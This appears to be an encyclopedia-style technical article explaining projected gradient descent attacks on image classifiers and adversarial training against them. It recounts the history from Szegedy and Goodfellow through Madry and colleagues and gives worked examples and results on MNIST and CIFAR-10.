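# Projected gradient descent attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers

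## Adversarial examples and the first gradient attacks (2013–2016)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method of attacking image classifiers. It follows the gradient of a neural network's error in many small steps to find a change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network give the wrong label. Adversarial training is a defence in which engineers apply the same attack to images during training and fit the network to the altered images.

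Adversarial training helps a great deal, but it is far from a complete defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, reports accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary network listed there labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. As of April 2026, the best adversarially trained network labels 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. It therefore mislabels about 26 in every 100 images under attack, including about six that it gets wrong even without an attack.

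### Images, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a vector, or list of numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other relevant dataset, has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures. Inception v3, a Google network that several early attack papers used, takes in 268,203 numbers per ImageNet picture. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1.

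From this vector the network computes one raw score per class, the logit z(k), and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is near zero when p(y) is near 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten logits for one altered image whose true class is number 4. The network still classifies the image correctly, but narrowly, with a logit of 1.438 for the true class and 1.036 for the runner-up. Softmax over all ten logits gives these two classes probabilities of 30.25% and 20.24%, so the loss is −log 0.3025 = 1.196.

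A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the 3,072 numbers in the image, and changes those numbers to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, computes both gradients. An attack that has access to the weights and gradients is called a white-box attack.

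### How small is small

The change to the image is a vector δ, with one entry for each number in the image. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries, its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. Researchers choose one of these norms and set a limit ε on it.

The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Any number of values may move. If all 3,072 values in an image move by the full amount, δ has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on all three measures, which is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, although few people would spot the change. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. These norms only roughly approximate what people see,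 and Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it. The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack.

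### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption, held by most people in computer vision, that a tiny change to an image does not change a good network's answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that made the network answer l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched for a weight c at which the network answered l. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients.

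The attack worked on every image and network tested. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich, at an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. So the size of the change matters much less than its direction, and random sampling almost never finds the directions that cause errors.

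The changes also carried over between networks, so their effect was not only an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. When they scaled the changes up to a distortion of 0.1, a differently shaped network trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the examples, and a network trained only on the other half misclassified 43%. Noise of the same size caused errors on under 3% of images.

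Gradient attacks also have a separate origin in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, including support vector machines and neural networks.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues already wanted to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, but L-BFGS was too slow for this. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the L-BFGS search with a formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

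The derivation starts by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the image near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can pick each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ goes to the end of that range that has the same sign as gᵢ, and its value there is ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every entry gives the attack:

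x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The sizes of the gᵢ do not appear in the formula for x′ because the limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker should move even entries with a weak effect by the full ε.

A made-up but reasonable example shows how the small terms add up. If ε = 8/255 and every entry of g has an absolute value of 0.01, each colour value adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but all 3,072 together add 0.96. That rise would lower the true class's probability from 90% to about 34%, low enough for another class to win. If the signs are chosen by coin flips instead of from the gradient, most of the terms cancel, and the loss typically rises or falls by only 0.017, some 55 times less. This is why noise had so little effect on the MNIST networks.

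Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same argument for a single linear unit. If its n weights have an average size m, the attack shifts its output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input is fixed. They also took linear behaviour to be the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, a stronger claim than is needed to explain why the attack works. For logistic regression, FGSM gives exactly the worst change possible within the limit. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits at the same limit, with an average confidence of 97.6% on them. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The MNIST limit, about 64/255, is large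 by later standards, although the digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to rescaled data and can't be compared directly with 8/255.

### Many small steps

FGSM relies on the linear approximation over the whole distance ε, but real networks are nonlinear. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the effect on ImageNet with an ordinary Inception v3. Their one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that moves toward the class the network considers least likely, left 27.2% of images correctly classified at ε = 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the limit grows, since every change allowed at 8/255 is still allowed at 16/255, so the accuracy rose because the larger step overshot.

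The same authors had already published a remedy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a study of whether adversarial images still work after printing and photographing, introduced the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and repeats

x ← Clip(x + α · sign(g))

with a fresh gradient g at every step. Clip pulls each colour value back to within ε of the original and inside the range 0 to 255. They set α to one pixel step and used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) rounds, which comes to 10 at ε = 8. That is enough to reach the edge of the allowed region and to change course on the way. PGD, which came into general use in 2017, is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point.

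The ImageNet results from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* show accuracy under three attacks on the ordinary network, whose clean accuracy is about 78%:

| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

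Iteration makes a mediocre attack nearly perfect in the second row but helps very little in the third. The two rows differ only in the quantity the attack tries to increase. The cross-entropy loss is a plausible cause of the gap. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is p(y) − 1, which approaches zero as the network becomes almost certain of the right answer. Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, this shrinkage has no effect until rounding makes the gradient exactly zero and leaves the attack without a direction to follow.

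### The Carlini–Wagner attack and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner treated the choice of objective as a question for experiment. They compared seven candidates on MNIST, asking each to produce a randomly chosen wrong label t with as small an ℓ2 change as possible. The one they adopted works on logits:

f(x′) = max( [largest z(i) with i ≠ t] − z(t), −κ )

With κ = 0, f reaches zero exactly when the score for class t equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ requires a more confident misclassification. The full attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), tunes c by binary search, and expresses the pixel values through a tanh function to keep them between 0 and 1.

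Computing the margin from logits instead of softmax probabilities raised the attack's success rate from 44% to 100% with the same solver. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but needed changes about a quarter larger on average than the logit margin did (4.35 against 3.47). Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, which seems harsh because three others often failed to find an adversarial example.

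When any wrong label will do, the margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. It is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, which is not true of cross-entropy. In Liu and colleagues' example, a second altered version of the same image has a logit of 2.864 for the true class and 3.367 for class 6, so the network misclassifies it. Yet its cross-entropy is 1.057, lower than the 1.196 of the version that the network classified correctly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the correctly classified version, even though its margin loss is −0.40 and that of the misclassified version is +0.50.

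Carlini and Wagner also ran their ℓ∞ attack against the older ones on ordinary networks, with a random target label and with ε free to grow until the attack worked. On CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded for 51% of images, the iterative method for 100% and their own for 100%. On ImageNet the figures were 2%, 99% and 100%, and their attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.006 where the iterative method needed 0.01. Most of the gain over FGSM thus came from iterating. (With any wrong label allowed, all three always succeeded on ImageNet, so FGSM's weakness depends a good deal on the task.)

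The new objective mattered far more against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and then removes the division. Training under this division produces much larger logits, whose absolute values summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 without the defence. Softmax then outputs almost exactly 1 and 0, the gradient rounds to zero, and attacks based on cross-entropy make no progress. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which bypass softmax, succeeded on 100% of images, so the defence had not removed the adversarial examples.

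### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Strictly, a network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed change causes an error. A successful attack shows that an image doesn't count towards this share, but a failed attack is inconclusive because it tries only a handful of the possible changes. At 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 possible images. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

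Accuracy under FGSM can be a loose upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, tested at 8/255, had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

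Testers can tighten their estimate of accuracy under attack in a few ways. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist, recommends checking that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the perturbation limit is very large. If either check fails, the attack is probably broken. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that anyone has credibly found. Its second-placed CIFAR-10 network would have ranked first with its 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard test, but a further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

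A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verification program proves that no allowed change alters the answer. This share cannot exceed accuracy under attack. For one small network on RobustBench, certified accuracy is 32.24% and accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. That network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. RobustBench gives no certified accuracy for the network at the top of its list, so that network's 73.71% accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

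## The PGD attack and training against it (2017)

By 2016 researchers had an effective iterative attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on FGSM images. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues at MIT combined the two ideas by training networks on images attacked in many small steps. They argued that a network that withstands this attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), will withstand every other gradient-based attack. The attack used in training has changed little since. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start as one of its training attacks.

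### The attack, line by line

PGD takes an image x, its true label y, a size limit ε, a step size α and a number of steps. With an ℓ∞ limit and pixel values between 0 and 1, one run works like this:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random from the range −ε to +ε, and clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, at the current point x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(∇L) to δ.
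4. Project δ back inside the limit: lower any entry above +ε to +ε, and raise any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1 again, so that it stays a valid image.
6. Return to line 2 until the steps run out, then check the network's answer on x + δ.

The method is called gradient "descent" even though it increases the loss. Optimisation routines conventionally minimise, and increasing the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss.

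The basic iterative method of 2016 has no random start, so a second run on the same image would repeat the first. With PGD, testers can run the attack several times from different random points, using what they call restarts, and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. For example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacks small classifiers of clothing images with 20 steps of 0.25ε and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

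### Projecting onto the limit

To project a point onto a set is to replace it with the nearest point of that set. For an ℓ∞ limit this is easy because each entry of δ has its own range:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

The same projection can also keep each pixel within its valid range. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) gives each pixel value a lower bound of max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and an upper bound of min(xᵢ + ε, 1). With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 250 on the 0–255 scale can fall to 242 but rise only to 255.

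An ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole vector, so the projection shrinks every entry by the same factor:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

If δ = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the ℓ2 projection gives (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the direction of δ, while the ℓ∞ projection gives (1, 1), which changes it. In their ℓ2 attacks, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its signs. Among all steps of a given ℓ2 length, this one increases the linear approximation of the loss the most, just as the sign step does for a given ℓ∞ length. Clipping the pixels afterwards can't break the ℓ2 limit, because it only moves values back toward the original image.

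### A two-pixel example

Imagine an image with two pixels. Let a and b be the changes to them in units of ε, so that the limit is |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1, and let the margin loss be

g(a, b) = −0.4 + 0.5a + b(0.1 − a)

The attack succeeds when g is above 0. The rate of change of g is 0.5 − b with respect to a, and 0.1 − a with respect to b. Both are positive at the original image, (0, 0), so FGSM takes a full step to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives g = 0.2 there, so the attack should succeed. The true value is −0.8, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the image unchanged. The approximation misses the term −ab, which subtracts 1 at (1, 1) but has no effect on the gradient at (0, 0).

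Sign steps of 0.25 from the same point, with a fresh gradient each time, avoid this:

| Step | a | b | g | Next move of a | Next move of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | up | up |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.3125 | up | down |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | up | down |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.1375 | up | down |

Once a passes 0.1, raising b lowers g, so the new gradient reverses the direction of b. The attack succeeds at the third step. If it continues, it reaches (1, −0.5). The next step would take a to 1.25, but the projection returns a to 1 while b keeps falling. The attack ends in the corner (1, −1), where g = 1.

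A random start can lead somewhere else. From (−0.6, 0.3), the same steps pass through (−0.35, 0.55), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.85, 1), and end at (−1, 1), where g is only 0.2. That corner is a local maximum because no small allowed move from it raises g. The attack therefore never reaches the better corner from this start. The attack succeeds at both corners here, but if the constant in g were −0.7 instead of −0.4, only a run that reached (1, −1) would succeed, and a tester who ran the attack only once might wrongly count the image as safe.

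### Step size and number of steps

In the same example, an attack with a step size of 1 jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both signs reverse, then back to (0, 0), and repeats this forever. An attack with three steps of 0.1 also fails, because neither pixel can change by more than 0.3, and g is at most −0.19 anywhere in that smaller square. Steps must be small enough to follow the bends in the loss, but long enough in total to cross the allowed region.

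With a random start, an entry of δ may begin at −ε when its best value is +ε, 2ε away. For some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which add up to 2.5ε, so the attack can reach the boundary from any start and still move along it. Their training attacks were shorter, with seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where ε was 8/255. An entry that starts at −8/255 can then reach only +6/255. Their 20-step test attack with the same step size can reach +8/255 from the same start.

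Beyond these minimum requirements, the best setting depends on the network. In 100-step attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, *ME-Net* (2019) reports that the smallest step size tried, 2/255, was the strongest against both its own defence and Mądry and colleagues' method. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that, on a different network, steps of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) made a stronger attack than smaller steps of 0.007. Testers therefore try several values. Extra steps tend to stop helping fairly soon, and in Durgule's experiments the loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

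### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues asked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for example all δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Statisticians have studied problems of this type since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

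This objective gives attacks and defences a common goal. FGSM and PGD are both methods for approximately solving the inner problem, and training on FGSM images amounts to replacing the inner maximum with its linear approximation. The objective also provides a criterion for a successful defence. If an image's worst-case cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no attack within the limit can change the predicted class. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks and offered no such criterion.

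The criterion depends on the true maximum of the loss, but PGD can fall short of it, so Mądry and colleagues needed separate evidence that PGD comes close.

For each batch of images, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" runs PGD against the current network from a fresh random start, replaces the images with the attacked versions, and makes one ordinary weight update on those. The paper reports no benefit from restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

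### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The weight update in this loop treats δ as a constant. That needs a justification, because when the weights change, the worst δ changes with them. Mądry and colleagues appealed to a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Write the worst-case loss of one image as

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient is continuous. Then the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in a direction h is

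φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the changes that attain the maximum. If exactly one change attains it, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. The trainer can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and compute gradients as usual.

Real networks break these conditions in several ways. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their loss has kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues reply that these kinks form a set of measure zero, which training will never hit in practice, and this seems reasonable.

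PGD also returns local maxima, as the two-pixel example showed, whereas the theorem concerns global ones. Their answer is to consider a smaller set of changes within which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that set, but it may raise the loss for changes outside it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) constructs a case in which a suboptimal δ gives a gradient of exactly zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

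A more surprising problem arises when several changes tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. A simple counterexample is the loss wδ, with one weight w and one change δ between −1 and 1, which has a worst-case loss of |w|. At w = 0 every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1 and training lowers w, say to −0.1. The worst change is now δ = −1, and the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.1. No choice of learning rate avoids this. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way must lower it, but a different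 δ may become the maximiser in that direction.

This would be fairly harmless if the loss were convex in the weights, but a deep network's loss is not. With a convex loss, according to the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any single maximiser is a valid subgradient. That is enough for training to converge with shrinking steps, even if some steps increase the loss.

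Ties or near-ties in loss also look common. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Latorre's co-author Cevher plots attacks on the same image from different starting points, and they end at clearly separate points with similar losses. When the losses are close but not equal, the update still lowers the worst-case loss, but only if it is small enough that no other perturbation becomes the worst case.

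Latorre and colleagues derived a corrected update rule. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training did for networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. But the researchers concede that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. The case for adversarial training therefore rests on experiments. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during Mądry and colleagues' training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports good robustness in practice against the kind of change used in training.

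### Does PGD find the worst case?

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's final loss depends on its starting point, since a network's loss has many local maxima within the allowed region. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

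The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one endpoint to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, like the corner (−1, 1) in the two-pixel example, so a single step along the gradient could not have found them.

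From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradients, will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD is secure against all first-order attackers. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher is considered secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist but thought gradient methods would not easily find them. One version of their abstract describes a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary", which became "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the version they published at a 2018 conference.

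The clustering is evidence for the conjecture, but not enough to establish it. All 100,000 runs used PGD on the same objective, so they show only that PGD's results are consistent across runs. A different first-order attack, with another loss function or another way of choosing steps, might do better. Cross-entropy is also only a rough guide to whether the label changes, so runs with similar losses can differ in whether they succeed, and a single successful run is enough for the attack to succeed.

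Restarts lower measured accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack was 57.4%. Raising the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered it to 57.2%. An outside tester, Marius Mosbach, then used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and got 52.9%. The sampling error for that many images is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the drop is probably due to the restarts.

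Durgule's results suggest that the shape of the loss curve is an unreliable guide to robustness. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves during a PGD attack. The number of steps before the network first gave a wrong answer distinguished them much better.

### Results on MNIST

For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and a limit of ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly and 6.4% under FGSM. They then trained it against 40 PGD steps of 0.01. Its results were as follows:

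| Attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |

Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and the network still classified almost 90% of digits correctly under the strongest attack in the table. Running the attack 20 times lowered accuracy more than running it once with two and a half times as many steps. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which had been very effective against defensive distillation, was slightly weaker than cross-entropy here, which fits the conjecture that other attacks would find little that PGD had missed. Attacks made without access to the weights, using a separately trained copy of the network,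 were weaker still and left accuracy at 95.7% or above.

The network's weights explain part of this success. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and at ε = 0.3 an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so a suitable threshold removes that change completely. Adversarial training produced these filters without being designed to do so. Thresholds alone were not enough, however. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

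The trick has limits. Accuracy fell sharply once ε went a little above 0.3, probably because the thresholds suited that exact value. It also depends on images with few intermediate shades, so the MNIST result gives little reason to expect the same on photographs. (Under an ℓ2 limit, the thresholds seem to have misled PGD into overstating the network's robustness.)

### Results on CIFAR-10

The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard type of deep image classifier, at its usual width and with layers ten times wider, both at a limit of 8/255.

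| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual width | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Usual width | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. As far as Mądry and colleagues knew, no earlier defence had reached this level against such a range of attacks, but they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Training on FGSM images instead of PGD images resulted in 0.0% accuracy under PGD at either width.

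Thirty steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced the wide network's accuracy to 46.8%, so the attack was again slightly weaker than PGD on cross-entropy. Seven-step PGD images made on an independently and adversarially trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Images made on a copy with ordinary training had little effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. An attacker without the weights would therefore do best to train a network adversarially and make the images on it.

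Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack a network of this kind in *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They kept its weights secret until December 2017, then opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Twenty steps of PGD left the network with 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted the same attack with ten restarts, which lowered accuracy to 45.21%, and a different method called the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which lowered it to 44.71%. After more than eight months of open competition, accuracy had fallen by only about 2.3 points, and ten restarts of ordinary PGD were enough for most of that drop. The first-order conjecture held up quite well on this network, at least against the attacks of the time.

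### The role of network size

Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs larger networks than ordinary classification does. They argued geometrically that a robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the points, while an ordinary one only has to separate the points themselves. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through many of the boxes, so the boundary has to bend more.

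The clearest evidence that network size matters for PGD training comes from MNIST. The smallest network tested had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and each subsequent network was twice the size of the last. Small networks learned to classify the digits well under ordinary training, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks learned to classify attacked digits, and the worst-case loss fell as size increased.

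On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy after PGD training by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. The largest effect was on the training images, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. With a loss that low, the wide network can have given the correct class a probability below one half (a cross-entropy above log 2) on at most about 3% of the attacked training images. It therefore classified nearly all of them correctly, yet it failed on half of the test images under the same seven-step attack. The network had more than enough capacity to fit the training set, and the remaining problem was that its robustness did not carry over to new images.

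### What the training costs

Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure it in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training update takes about three, one for the output and the equivalent of two for the gradients. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs the gradient only for the image, not the weights.

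By this count, K steps of PGD followed by a weight update take as much computation as 2K + 3 forward passes. The seven-step CIFAR-10 training of 2017 therefore takes 17, nearly six times as much as ordinary training, and the 40-step MNIST training takes 83, about 28 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps and count 27 forward passes, nine times as much as ordinary training. Their figure is higher than the formula's 23 because their training loss also compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

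Testing can take even more computation per image than training. The strongest MNIST attack, with 100 steps and 20 runs, needs about 4,000 forward passes per digit, while normal classification needs one. That is practical for a small network and 10,000 test digits, but not for a training loop that goes through the whole training set many times. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against a weaker attack than the one they used for their hardest test.

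## Perturbations the network was not trained on (2017 onwards)

The min–max objective covers only the set of changes S that the attack searches during training, so it gives no reason to expect robustness to a larger change, a change measured in another norm, or a rotation of the whole image. From late 2017, researchers tested adversarially trained networks on such changes. The networks usually did much worse on them, with some exceptions.

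### Raising the limit

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on PGD images at 8/255 and then attacked them at limits from 4/255 to 24/255, as part of their tests of a new attack called SDM. Ordinary PGD had these success rates:

| Dataset | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 56.6% | 78.8% | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.1% | 77.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

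The success rates seem to include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, because the same paper lists "success rates" of 21% to 49% for ImageNet networks under no attack. Accuracy under attack is then 100% minus the success rate. On CIFAR-10, it falls from about 43% at the training limit to 7.9% at twice that limit, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

The decline on CIFAR-10 is steady, whereas the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply just past 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that a limit of 0.34 was enough to fool that network on half of the digits.

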